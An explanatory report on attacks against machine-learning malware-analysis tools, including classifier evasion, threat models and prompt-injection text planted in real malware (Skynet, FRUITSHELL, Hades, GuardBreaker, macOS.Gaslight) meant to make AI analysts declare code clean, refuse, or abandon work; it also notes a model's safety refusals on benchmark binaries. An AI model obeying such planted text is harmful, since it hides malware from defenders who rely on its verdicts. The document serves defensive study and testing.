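# How adversaries subvert machine-learning tools for malware reverse engineering: vulnerable algorithms and defences

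## How malware is taken apart and where machine learning is used

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over other people's computers. Malware analysis means finding out what a particular piece of malware does. Analysts rarely have the source code, so they usually work from the binary, a compiled program file of machine code and data that is very hard for a person to read. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its binary. Static analysis examines the file without running it, while dynamic analysis runs it in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and records its behaviour.

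There are far too many files for people to read. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of roughly 732,000 new malicious samples a day. Machine-learning models therefore do much of the triage, the first sorting that decides which files receive deeper analysis, and newer models help with that analysis too. All of these models process material that the malware's author wrote, so the author can try to mislead them. The ways to mislead them differ because each kind of model takes in a different part of the evidence.

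Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, for example, describes a 253-kilobyte Windows file that the company's researchers picked up from VirusTotal on 28 May 2026. VirusTotal runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus engines. The file was a variant of LOTUSLITE, a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder remote control of a machine) that the security company Acronis had recently documented.

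### Signatures, and what is inside a Windows file

Antivirus software starts with the check that takes the least effort, comparing the file with signatures, which are fixed descriptions of known malware such as a hash (a short fingerprint of all the file's bytes), a characteristic run of bytes or a known server address. Signatures are fast and reliable for files that someone has already studied, but weak against new variants. The LOTUSLITE file behaved like the documented family, but its hash was not on Acronis's list, and its file names, install folder and registry entries all differed. One of 72 engines on VirusTotal flagged it on the day Microsoft picked it up, and seven of 70 did a week later.

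When no signature matches, the software has to classify the file by its contents. Windows programs and their libraries use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers, which record the processor the program needs, when it was built, the size of its parts and the address where execution starts. The sections follow, usually one for machine code and others for constants, changeable data and resources such as icons. An import table lists the Windows functions that the program uses, for instance to open a network connection or to write to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. An export table lists functions that other programs can use. The data also contains readable text, which analysts call strings. Some files also have a publisher's digital signature, or extra bytes after the last section.

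Windows can run a program even when some of this information is false. A wrong starting address breaks the program, but the build date and exported names can be false. The LOTUSLITE file is a dynamic-link library (DLL), a file of functions that another program loads. Its export table lists banking and QR-code functions, but most of them only show a message box or quit.

### The static classifier

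A malware classifier is a model that labels a file as malicious or benign, or assigns it to a malware family (a group of programs that share code or an origin). Two designs are the most common at this stage.

A feature-based model uses properties that experts chose to extract, such as the functions a file imports, the sizes of its sections, how random their contents look, and the values in its headers. Software converts these properties into a list of numbers, from which the model computes a score. The model is often a set of boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. The operator sets a threshold, and the product blocks files that score above it or passes them on for analysis. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, the share of benign files wrongly flagged, but lets more malware through.

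Features can come from a file's execution as well as its stored contents. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a boosted-tree model that ran on customers' machines. Its input was the sequence of processor instructions as the antivirus program emulated the file (imitated its execution in software). On 3 February 2018, the model caught a wave of Emotet, a banking trojan.

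A byte-level model is a neural network that learns its own features from a file's raw bytes, instead of relying on features chosen by experts, and outputs the same kind of score. This removes the need to guess in advance which properties matter, but nobody fully knows which ones the model uses. They may include bytes that don't affect what the program does. In the Emotet case, deep networks in the cloud analysed the file's full content and its sandbox behaviour, and Microsoft credits them with identifying the malware family after the other classifiers had already blocked the file.

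In Microsoft's description of its own product, engines on the device act first, and the device sends metadata or the file itself to the cloud for unknown threats. In an older account, Microsoft wrote that local models and rules handled "the vast majority" of scanned objects, and that the cloud was used only for the rare cases they could not settle. So a small, fast model with partial information makes most of the decisions.

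### Packing and obfuscation

Static models read the file on disk, which may look nothing like the program that runs. Packing compresses or encrypts a program and wraps it in a small loader that restores the original in memory at run time, so a classifier that is given a packed file mostly reads the wrapper. Obfuscation makes a program's code harder to follow without changing its behaviour, for example by tangling the order of execution or translating parts of the code into the instructions of a private virtual machine. Many protected programs also check whether they are running under a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a running program. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) describes the effect as degraded decompiler output and unreliable dynamic analysis.

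Packing and obfuscation don't prove that a program is malicious, since commercial software vendors use both to protect their code. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) tells analysts to challenge an AI agent that calls packing or anti-debugging malicious, because clean software uses both. A classifier that has learned to treat packed programs as malware will perform well on a test set where the packed programs are mostly malicious, but will then flag many clean programs elsewhere.

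### The sandbox

Running the file in a sandbox gets around some of this, because a packed program has to unpack itself before it can do anything. The sandbox logs the files the program writes, the registry entries it changes, the processes it starts and the servers it contacts. A behaviour model uses that log to classify the program as malicious or benign, or to assign it to a malware family.

Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) follows one ransomware file through this stage. A tenth customer, in Ukraine, downloaded the file fourteen minutes after the first customer encountered it. By then, a classifier using data from the sandbox run, which Microsoft calls detonation, had judged the file to be malware, so the cloud service blocked it immediately. After that, a client only had to send the file's hash to the service.

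A sandbox shows only what the program did during a few minutes on one machine. Code that waits for a command, a date or a particular victim may stay idle, and a DLL such as the LOTUSLITE file may do very little without the program that normally loads it. To find out what else the program could do, an analyst or a tool has to read the code.

### Disassembly and decompilation

A disassembler translates machine code into a listing of processor instructions. A decompiler turns machine code into approximate, readable source code, usually resembling C. Ghidra and IDA Pro, two widely used tools, do both.

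Compilation discards much of what makes source code readable, including comments and variable types, and developers commonly strip the symbol table, which lists function names. On the processors that most Windows machines use, instructions vary in length, so a disassembler that starts one byte off can produce a plausible but wrong listing. Tools must first work out where each function begins and ends.

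Models help recover lost function boundaries and names. A function-boundary model takes in bytes or instructions and marks the addresses where functions start. If it misses one, every later tool that works function by function misses it too. A name-recovery model takes in a function's decompiled code and proposes a name for it, and often names and types for its variables. The output is a guess about meaning, but later readers tend to accept it because they read the name before the code.

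Names that come with the file are no more reliable. One function in the LOTUSLITE file is named as if it unregisters a driver, a component that works deep inside the operating system, but it actually writes the registry entry that restarts the malware at the next logon. Microsoft warns that a less thorough agent would have reported driver-level activity, leading defenders to build detection rules for behaviour that may not exist.

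### Matching code to known code

Most of the code in a typical program is reused. The client for the messaging program Slack, for example, contains more than 500,000 functions, most of them from third-party libraries (Zorz, 2026, *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*). Analysts can skip library code they recognise, while code they recognise from an earlier attack is a clue to the malware family.

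Analysts use a code-similarity model to search a database of known code for functions similar to a given one. The model takes in a function, as instructions or as a graph of its branches, and outputs a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training moves the vectors of similar functions closer together and those of unrelated functions further apart. To compare functions with vectors *u* and *v*, the software commonly computes the cosine of the angle between them, *u·v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. It then returns the closest entries in the database.

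Older tools such as BinDiff compare the structure of programs without a learned vector, and a high similarity score from them does not establish that two programs behave the same way. Researchers at the security company Intezer had AI agents write new source code for a sample of the TinyTurla-NG backdoor, then used BinDiff to compare the compiled result with the original. Zorz reports that BinDiff matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and put the pair at 92.8% similarity. Intezer's researchers called this "a statement about shape" and checked behaviour separately, function by function. Learned similarity scores need the same caution, because two functions can have nearly the same shape and still differ in a single comparison that changes what they do.

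### The assistant and the analyst

A language-model assistant is a large language model that reads the output of these tools and explains, judges or investigates a binary. In the simplest arrangement, it reads a decompiled function and writes a paragraph explaining it. An agent also chooses which tool to run next, reads the result and continues until it has a report. Such set-ups have spread quickly. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes an open-source project that connects coding agents to Ghidra, IDA and a similar tool, and that had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub.

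Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype from August 2025, carries the agent arrangement through to a verdict. Its steps, as Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* sets them out, follow those of a human analyst:

1. Automated tools identify the file's type, structure and areas of interest.
2. Analysis frameworks, among them Ghidra, reconstruct the control-flow graph, a map of which pieces of code can lead to which.
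3. The language model goes through key functions one at a time, calling further tools and summarising what it finds.
4. Each finding goes into a "chain of evidence", a log that a person can audit later.
5. A validator checks the claims in the draft report against that log and against statements from human experts, and the system then classifies the file as malicious or benign.

The log records the provenance of each piece of evidence, meaning where in the sample it was found and with which tool. In one published case, the model took a function for an anti-debugging trick, and the validator marked that claim as unsupported. The verdict that the file was malicious still stood, because the file was a tool for killing antivirus programs.

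A person still decides how the organisation responds. The analyst's report normally gives a verdict, a description of behaviour, the malware family if there is one, and indicators, such as file names and server addresses, that let others search for the same malware. Zeltser distinguishes work led by the agent from work led by the analyst. When the agent leads, it plans, runs the tools and interprets the output, but in both cases the analyst verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. Much of the checking is mundane, such as establishing whether an indicator came from the sample or from a tool's own help text, and whether a tool found nothing or crashed.

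The analysis of the LOTUSLITE file shows the division of labour between Ire and human researchers. Ire used only its decompiler-based tools, in a single run, with no information about the file's origin. It described the install routine, the format of the network traffic and the commands that the backdoor accepts, and classified the file as malicious. It did not name the malware family, which Microsoft's researchers identified afterwards by comparing Ire's report with Acronis's.

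### How good the assistants have become

Analysts rely on these systems because they work, and the systems have improved very fast. The most demanding public benchmark is SRE-Bench, which Spence and colleagues introduced in August 2026. Models may recognise public code from their training data, so experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs from scratch, averaging about 16,900 lines each. They compiled these in different ways, with and without layers of protection, into 262 binaries, each with six automatically graded tasks.

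When the benchmark appeared, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, completed an average of 61.4% of the tasks per binary and all six tasks on 31.5% of binaries. Protection cut its mean score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6. Weaker models relied more on symbols. Stripping these out removed 50–71% of the score of the four weakest models, compared with 10–15% for GPT-5.6 Sol and two Anthropic models.

Those figures were out of date within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has a success rate of 88.0% on a single attempt and 99.2% within four, where success means completing every task on a binary. Protection and missing names make little difference to its success rate. Spence and colleagues, who added the model to a revised version of their paper, explain that the 88.0% comes from runs with cyber safeguards off and no budget cap. With the public safeguards on, Astra fully solved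 149 of the 181 binaries on which it produced a gradable result, or 82.3%. Refusals on safety grounds account for many of the 81 binaries without a gradable result. For an analyst with an ordinary account, the success rate is nearer 149 out of 262, or 57%.

The benchmark provides limited evidence about malware triage for two reasons. Its malware is harmless Linux code, and the task is to write a clean-up tool for it rather than decide whether a file is malicious. The 99.2% result also depends on a hidden grader to identify the right answer. Astra produced both right and wrong submissions for 69 of the 262 binaries, and an analyst facing an unknown file has no grader to tell them apart.

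Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine language models two small challenges that human analysts had already attempted, and scored everyone on the same seven points of understanding. Three models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) came within one point of the top human group on both challenges. People went back to functions repeatedly, while strong agents jumped across the binary, fetched a lot of code and seldom returned to it, which presumably gave them fewer chances to correct an early misreading. Fetching so much code also runs into a size limit. Among 4,000 real programs, between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group of programs, were too large in decompiled form for a model that can hold a million tokens (word fragments) at once.

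The best published results for an agent's verdicts on whether files are malicious are still Project Ire's, and they are more than a year old. On a public set of Windows drivers, it reached a precision of 0.98 (98% of the files it called malicious were malicious) and a recall of 0.83 (it found 83% of the malicious ones). Microsoft then tried it on nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's automated systems could classify. Precision was 0.89 and recall 0.26, so it missed about three quarters of the malware. According to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, said that the agent contradicted a human expert and turned out to be right in several cases, but he didn't give a count. Microsoft plans to ship the system inside Defender, its security product, as Binary Analyzer, according to Microsoft's *Project Ire*.

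Microsoft also says the underlying difficulty is that malware classification has no computable validator. No program can check whether "benign" is the right answer, although one can check whether a decoder reproduces a file exactly.

### What a wrong verdict hides

An adversary can cause a wrong verdict in several ways. Evasion means changing a malicious program so that a trained model misjudges it but the program still works. Researchers measure evasion by the attack success rate, the share of samples that the model judged correctly before the attack and misjudges after it. Poisoning means tampering with training data or labels so that the model learns something false. Prompt injection means placing text in material that a language model reads, in order to steer the model as if the text were an instruction. Text can also mislead without giving instructions. The LOTUSLITE file contains a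 plainly visible string in which its author claims to be Mustang Panda, the hacking group that Acronis suspects on other grounds. The string may be a leftover, a boast or a false clue, and Microsoft's researchers left the attribution open.

The damage from an error depends on the stage at which it occurs, and errors at triage are the hardest to notice. Suppose a company receives 100,000 files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its classifier detects 99% of malware with a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier flags 990 malicious files and 990 of the 99,000 benign ones. It therefore sends 1,980 files for deeper analysis, half of them harmless, and misses 10 malicious files.

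Ire had a false positive rate of 4% on the hard files, which, together with its precision and recall, implies that a little over half of those files were malicious. If its recall and false positive rate were the same in the company's stream, Ire would catch 260 malicious files and flag 3,960 benign ones. Only about 6% of its alarms would be right, largely because malware is rare in the stream.

Now let one attacker prepare a campaign of 50 files, among the 1,000, that the company's classifier misses 80% of the time.

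| Per day | Ordinary malware only | With the 50-file campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 990 | about 950 |
| Malicious files missed | 10 | about 50 |
| Benign files flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Files sent onward | 1,980 | about 1,940 |
| Correct verdicts, all files | 99.0% | 98.96% |

Forty of the campaign's files never reach a person. Overall accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points, and the analysts' queue gets 2% shorter, which looks like a quiet day. The detection rate drops from 99% to about 95%, but the company could see this only if it knew the true labels of files that nobody examined.

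The sandbox, the decompiler and the language-model assistant cannot correct the mistake if the file is never passed on from triage. Correction then depends on an infected customer, another vendor's detection, or a deliberate search for known behaviour, which is how the LOTUSLITE file was found. Until then the 40 files may stay in the company's archive labelled as benign, and if the team retrains its classifier on that archive, the next version learns from those labels.

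## Deciding which adversary to plan for

In the example of the 50-file campaign, the attacker's 80% success rate against the classifier was an assumption. Whether a real attacker could do as well depends on what they want, what they know about the classifier and what they can change. Security engineers call a written set of assumptions about these things a threat model. Calling a tool robust means little without a threat model, because a classifier can withstand an attacker who reuses old tricks and still fail against one who has a copy of the classifier.

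In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) divide a threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. They argue that each part should cover the whole system, because the machine-learning model is only one component of it. An attacker who knows everything about a classifier but nothing about the software that unpacks files for it has only limited knowledge of the system.

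### Goals

Research on malware classifiers mostly assumes that the attacker wants a benign verdict, but other wrong outputs can also help the attacker. If analysts only have time for the files at the top of their queue, a lower severity score keeps a file away from them just as well. A false family label sends the response team looking for the wrong files and servers. Attributing malware to the wrong author can lead a government to blame the wrong country, which may be worth more to a state attacker than staying hidden.

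Language-model assistants give attackers three more goals. The first is to make the assistant abort or refuse the analysis. The second is to exhaust its limits on tokens and running time, which a file full of filler or false leads may do before the agent reaches the malicious part. The third and most serious is to take control of the agent. Check Point Research points out in *In the Wild* (2025) that some set-ups let the model run shell commands, in which case the damage can go well beyond one wrong verdict.

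The adversary's goal determines what a tester has to count. Researchers usually compute the attack success rate from wrong verdicts, which leaves out refusals and reports that stop halfway. A team that counts only malicious files judged benign could therefore give a perfect score to an assistant that refused to read half the malware.

### Knowledge and reach

The best-informed attacker has the model itself. If it is a neural network, they can use its gradient to find the changes to the input that lower the malicious score fastest, and then make them. An attacker who sees only scores has to work by trial and error, submitting variants and keeping each change that lowers the score.

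If the product returns only a label, the attacker can't see most of their progress. Suppose the product blocks files that score above 0.5. A change that lowers a file's score from 0.95 to 0.60 gets the attacker most of the way to the threshold, but the label stays the same. An attacker who cannot query the product at all can train a substitute model on similar files, fool that model and hope the same changes also fool the product. They can also reuse a published trick.

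Real products rarely fit one of these levels neatly. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if its ordinary users may not learn whether anything happened, or when, or why. A company's malware triage is invisible to outsiders in this sense. The attacker may learn only that their program never reported back, and the cause could be a classifier, a sandbox or an employee who didn't open the attachment. An attacker who buys an antivirus product can test against its engine on their own machine as often as they like, but this reveals less about the vendor's cloud models and nothing about the target company's analysts. The attacker can also test on VirusTotal, but this gives the file to people who hunt for malware there.

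Papers often reduce all this to "white-box" (the attacker knows everything) and "black-box" (the attacker knows nothing). Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers use these terms inconsistently. Some white-box attackers have the training data and others don't, and one group's "gray-box" attacker has the same knowledge as another group's white-box attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend writing "perfect", "limited" or "zero" knowledge instead, and naming the component it applies to. They also want papers to specify exactly what output the attacker sees. Buyers should ask vendors for the same detail, because a classifier that resisted attackers who saw only its labels may quickly fail against one who sees its scores.

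What attackers can tamper with is separate from what they know. Most control only the malware sample, but some can also poison the training data, usually so that a later sample will evade detection. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that strategic rivals will try to infiltrate the development of machine-learning defences, either to extract information about a model or to corrupt its training data. Such attackers can compromise a product before the defender buys it.

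### From a list of numbers to a working program

An adversary with access to a feature-based model can fairly easily compute a set of feature values that the model would classify as benign, but building a program that has those values is much harder.

A toy classifier might use three features: the size of the file, how many functions it imports, and whether it imports the function that opens a network connection. An optimiser that works only on these numbers might produce a 2-kilobyte file with 400 imports and no network function. No such program exists, because the names of 400 functions don't fit into 2 kilobytes. Without the network function, a backdoor also couldn't contact its owner unless the author added other code to do the same job, which would change the numbers again.

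*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the real programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that represent them. Let *z* be a program and *φ* the procedure that extracts its features, so *φ*(*z*) is its list of numbers. Let *f* be the model's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign". The model classifies the program as benign when *f* is below zero.

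An attack in feature space looks for a change *δ* such that *f*(*φ*(*z*) + *δ*) < 0. An attack in problem space has to choose transformations *t* of the program itself:

minimise *f*(*φ*(*t*(*z*)))

The choice of *t* has to meet four conditions:

1. The attacker can actually carry out every step of *t*. Someone who has only the compiled file has fewer options than its author, who has the source code.
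2. *t*(*z*) behaves as *z* did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice this means that both give the same results on a chosen set of tests.
3. *t*(*z*) looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
4. *t*(*z*) survives preprocessing, for example by a tool that deletes code which never runs.

These conditions are a good way to judge a published attack. When Pierazzi and colleagues applied them to earlier attacks on Android classifiers, several looked weak. Grosse and colleagues only added entries to an app's manifest (the file that lists its permissions and components), and a check for unused permissions could remove some of these. Rosenberg and colleagues' attack left traces that a simple scan would find without machine learning. Yang and colleagues may have changed what the apps did, which would explain why so many of the altered apps failed.

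The fourth condition is stricter than a real attacker needs. It requires preprocessing to leave *t*(*z*) unchanged, but the attacker only needs the verdict to still be benign afterwards, so an attack can fail the condition and still work.

Changing a real program also alters features the attacker didn't mean to change. For example, an added library call needs valid arguments and may bring in other code that the function depends on. The resulting feature vector is *φ*(*z*) + *δ* + *η*, where *η* stands for these side effects. They can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually can't predict them, so the attacker searches by building a variant, scoring it and trying again.

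Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when such attacks exist. First, if no permitted change to the features produces a benign verdict, then no transformation of the program does either. A defender can rule out attacks by analysing the features alone, provided that the permitted changes include every change that transforming a real program could cause, which is hard to guarantee. Second, if a successful change to the features exists, and the attacker has transformations that can produce any permitted change exactly, then a working attack on the program exists too. People who attack image classifiers nearly meet this condition, since they can set each pixel separately. Malware authors have this freedom only for some features, such as the build date in a PE header, and they can limit their search to those. A defender can list the same features and measure how much the verdict depends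 on them.

The constraints make attacks harder to build but not rare. Pierazzi and colleagues tested their method on DREBIN, a classifier that checks which permissions, web addresses and other components an Android app contains, using a data set of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Their software copied working code from benign apps into malicious ones without removing anything, so the malicious functions stayed intact. The altered apps evaded both DREBIN and a version hardened against evasion, and each took a few minutes on average to make. The attack relied on perfect knowledge of the model, so the result is close to a worst case for that detector, and an outsider would find evasion harder. The detector used only static analysis, so a sandbox might still have caught the apps.

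### The dispute over realism

Pierazzi also co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, so everyone in this dispute accepts that such attacks are possible. The paper argues that researchers study attackers who hardly resemble the ones that security companies meet. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used images, and about 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. A fifth ran experiments on real systems.

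Apruzzese and colleagues then looked for such attacks in practice. A security company's phishing detector, built from several image classifiers, had marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers inspected about half of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). The phishers had blurred, stretched or cropped logos, or left out the company's name. People have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires knowledge of the model. The researchers admit that they can't be certain, because it is extremely difficult to tell whether somebody computed a change or guessed it.

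I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶ The evidence has a larger gap, which comes from where the pages were found.

These pages all came from the set that the detector was unsure about. A page that someone had altered well enough to get a confident benign score would not have been in that set, just as the 40 missed files in the triage example never reach a person. Crude tricks would therefore dominate the uncertain pages whether or not better attacks exist.

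The argument from cost is stronger. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote that for a criminal business the optimisation "is not the expensive part". Engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common costs more.

A 2021 contest gives some idea of the work involved. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but evaded seven detectors, which returned a probability for each page. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two made its last submission on day 42, but this overstates its work because it deliberately waited to see how the others did. One person working alone took third place in 12 days. The number of queries doesn't measure work either, since the fourth team probably automated its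 search and put in little human effort.

Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want threat models to include costs. The defender first estimates how likely an attack is from the attacker's expected gain and cost. The defender then combines that likelihood with the potential damage to assess the risk, and asks whether a countermeasure is worth its cost.

They accept that researchers should also study attackers with perfect knowledge. The reasons are that a defence should not depend on secrets staying secret, and that the resources an attack needs change over time. Much of what attackers needed in the 2021 contest was human time and skill, some of which AI can now replace. In *why metaphor may dictate your security strategy*, Cisco Talos draws on prompt logs that attackers left on machines. Novices were using AI to assemble buggy malware, while others used it as a software engineer and to speed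 up their search for vulnerabilities. A 2022 estimate of the resources an attack needs is therefore probably too high today.

### Planted text in real malware

Prompt injection has left much better evidence since 2025, because anyone can read the planted text. The text alone often shows what its author intended, but only a test or a documented incident can establish whether it worked.

Check Point Research described the first public case in June 2025. An anonymous user in the Netherlands had uploaded the program, which its author called Skynet, to VirusTotal. It contained text meant to make a model ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tried the file on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. The program was half-finished. It set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere.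 Check Point could only speculate about the motive, so Skynet may have been an experiment rather than a tool for real attacks.

The Cisco Talos post *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the practice to a slightly earlier program, FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an intruder remote control of a machine. In a comment at the top, its author tells any AI reader that the script is harmless and invents a purpose for it. Comments have no effect when a script runs, so this one can only be there to mislead an AI reader. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of the nine is a variant of FRUITSHELL, so their authors evidently thought the comment worth copying, though they may not have known whether it worked.

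Talos counted 84 samples with planted text, in four families, from January 2025 to July 2026. In its tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This is the most useful measurement of success so far, but it doesn't come from real incidents.

A 35% success rate is attractive when an attempt takes only a minute's work. If one target in ten lets a language model's verdict decide whether to block a file, planted text with that success rate would get the malware past an extra 3.5% of all targets. Attackers therefore have reason to keep copying the trick even if nobody ever proves that it worked. Because the text must be readable, defenders can in principle always detect it, as Fetterman notes, but they still have to recognise wording that nobody has used before.

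Other malware authors try to make the model refuse to analyse their code. Hades, which appeared in June 2026, is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software components that they install themselves. *Meet Hades* (Plumb, 2026) describes it as hiding in Python packages and spreading like a worm. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) summarises what two other security companies found in the campaign. Socket found forged system instructions and text likely to trigger a model's content policy, both placed before the malicious code. StepSecurity found an instruction to report the package as clean. Ferreira's (2026) headline, *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, says that the trick works, but the findings that ESET summarises describe the text's purpose and don't include a case of it fooling a scanner.

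GuardBreaker is ESET's name for a similar trick by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. In a script used against a target in Ukraine, the group included a comment written as a request for help with building a nuclear weapon. The comment was meant to make an AI scanner refuse and stop before it reached the code that downloads MATCHBOIL, a program, used only by this group, that installs further malware. The intent is clearer here than in any other case, because the script was part of a real attack and the group had already checked victims' machines for IDA and other analysis tools. There is no comparable evidence that the trick worked, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reporting names no model or product that the comment got past. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. That is plausible,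 but the comment took so little effort to add that the group may have included it without expecting one.

The most elaborate planted text is in macOS.Gaslight, a program that steals data from Apple computers and gives its operator remote control. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the security company SentinelOne's research arm, links the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, lack of memory, full disks and repeated failures. Their format imitates the markers an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the sample's data. An agent that took the messages for real might conclude that its session had broken down, and give up.

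This author had clearly thought about how such tools assemble their prompts, which FRUITSHELL's copiers did not need to do. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the messages work. No static engine on VirusTotal detected the file when SentinelLABS published its analysis, but the planted text is aimed at language models, so the lack of detections does not show that it works.

Attackers have also tried to exhaust the budget. ESET mentions a JavaScript package whose author repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can hold at once). Blind LLM Agents, an open-source tool, goes further. The developer Timo Zhang released it in late October 2026 to stop coding agents from copying commercial software. CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026) reports that SentinelLABS found 210 files on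 VirusTotal, dated between 31 October and 17 November, that matched its detection rules for the tool. At least five antivirus engines flagged 32 of them. Two appeared to be test builds of a banking trojan, probably variants of a Brazilian toolkit called Kremlin, and posed as SentinelOne's product.

SentinelLABS also tested the tool by briefing an agent on the decoys. The agent recovered the core behaviour of one of the two trojans without running it. On two of the tool's own demonstration files, agents recovered the main findings with or without a briefing, but the unbriefed agent hit its limit of 4 million tokens or 80 responses before finishing its report. Blind LLM Agents therefore failed to hide the malware but made the analysis longer, which might have been enough to defeat a pipeline that discards unfinished reports. The tool didn't protect the trojans from ordinary antivirus engines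 either, since 19 of them flagged each one. According to SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence*, defenders can also use the tool's traps as signatures.

These cases are a small part of the malware problem. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 samples that involve AI in any way, including many that have nothing to do with misleading an analyst. Only 12 were found on computers running endpoint protection from Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company. Most of the rest were proofs of concept, security tests and researchers' submissions. This count is weak evidence of how often such malware succeeds, because most of the 405 samples were never part of an attack, and one company's customers are only some of the possible victims. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) nevertheless uses it as evidence of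 that.

The record since 2025 supports Apruzzese and colleagues on methods. Nothing in these reports suggests that an attacker computed a gradient, and pasted text was enough for several of them. But the attackers, including groups aligned with two states, were targeting the models. The record is also heavily biased towards attacks that are easy to see. Anyone who reads planted text can tell what it is for, whereas a program whose author has adjusted its features to evade a classifier looks like any other program the classifier missed. More methodical attacks on assistants exist in the laboratory, including those in Crawford, Phillips and McClure's *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*.

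### Three adversaries to test against

A defender can't test against every combination of goal, knowledge and reach, but three profiles cover most of the important ones. The profiles are defined by the attacker's ability rather than affiliation, because affiliation doesn't reliably indicate how much skill an attack takes. UAC-0099 is aligned with a state, for example, but anyone could have written its GuardBreaker comment.

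| | Copier of known tricks | Patient criminal | State team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A benign verdict or a refusal | A benign verdict for a whole campaign | Long access to chosen targets, sometimes under a false name |
| Knowledge | Zero, with no queries | Labels, and scores where a product shows them | Perfect, as a planning assumption |
| Reach | The sample | The sample | The sample, its source code and perhaps the training data |
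| Effort | Minutes | Weeks | Months |

Any organisation that uses a language-model assistant should test against the copier first, because this attacker already exists and needs almost no resources. The test set is the malware researchers have already published. The tester gives the assistant each sample with and without the planted text, then compares the results to measure the text's effect. Benign verdicts, refusals and unfinished reports count as failures.

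One run per sample is not enough. A trick that works 35% of the time will fail in a single run 65% of the time, but it will fail in all of ten independent runs only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). A trick that works 5% of the time needs about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of working at least once.

The patient criminal buys the product, or one like it, and keeps adjusting the malware until it gets through. The two trojan builds protected with Blind LLM Agents fit this pattern, since the same submitter uploaded both to VirusTotal and there was no sign that anyone had distributed them. A defender can imitate this attacker by giving a test team the product, with the same output a customer sees, and a budget of queries. Successful teams in the 2021 contest used between 32 and about 1,000 queries per page, which suggests a scale for that budget. Those detectors returned probabilities and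 set no limit on submissions, so a product that returns only labels should take longer to evade.

The results should include the success rate at several budgets, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, and the hours of work needed to achieve it. Someone has to check that each altered program still works as it did before. Berlin's remark about cost suggests also measuring how many other samples the same change helps evade detection. A criminal can justify spending weeks on a change that protects a whole campaign, but probably not on one that protects a single file.

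A small company might reasonably stop there, but a ministry or defence contractor has to plan for a team that can rebuild its own tools from source. Such a team can meet the first of Pierazzi's conditions for a far wider range of changes than one that can only patch a finished file. Source code may also become easier to obtain, since criminals can have AI agents rewrite a program, as Intezer's researchers did with TinyTurla-NG.

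To test against this profile, the defender gives the test team the model's parameters, the preprocessing code and the source of a harmless stand-in for malware, and lets the team rewrite the stand-in freely. The team will probably beat any single model, so the defender should measure how long that takes and check what the sandbox and network logs still record after the classifier labels the file benign. A rebuilt backdoor still has to receive commands and send data back, so the defender can look for those actions even when everything else in the file has changed.

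## Testing malware classifiers

The copier, the patient criminal and the state team all meet the malware classifier before any other model. How much work they need to get past it depends largely on its input, because attackers can change some kinds of input far more easily than others. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) surveys detectors that use lists of features, raw bytes, images made from the file, graphs of its code or logs of its behaviour.

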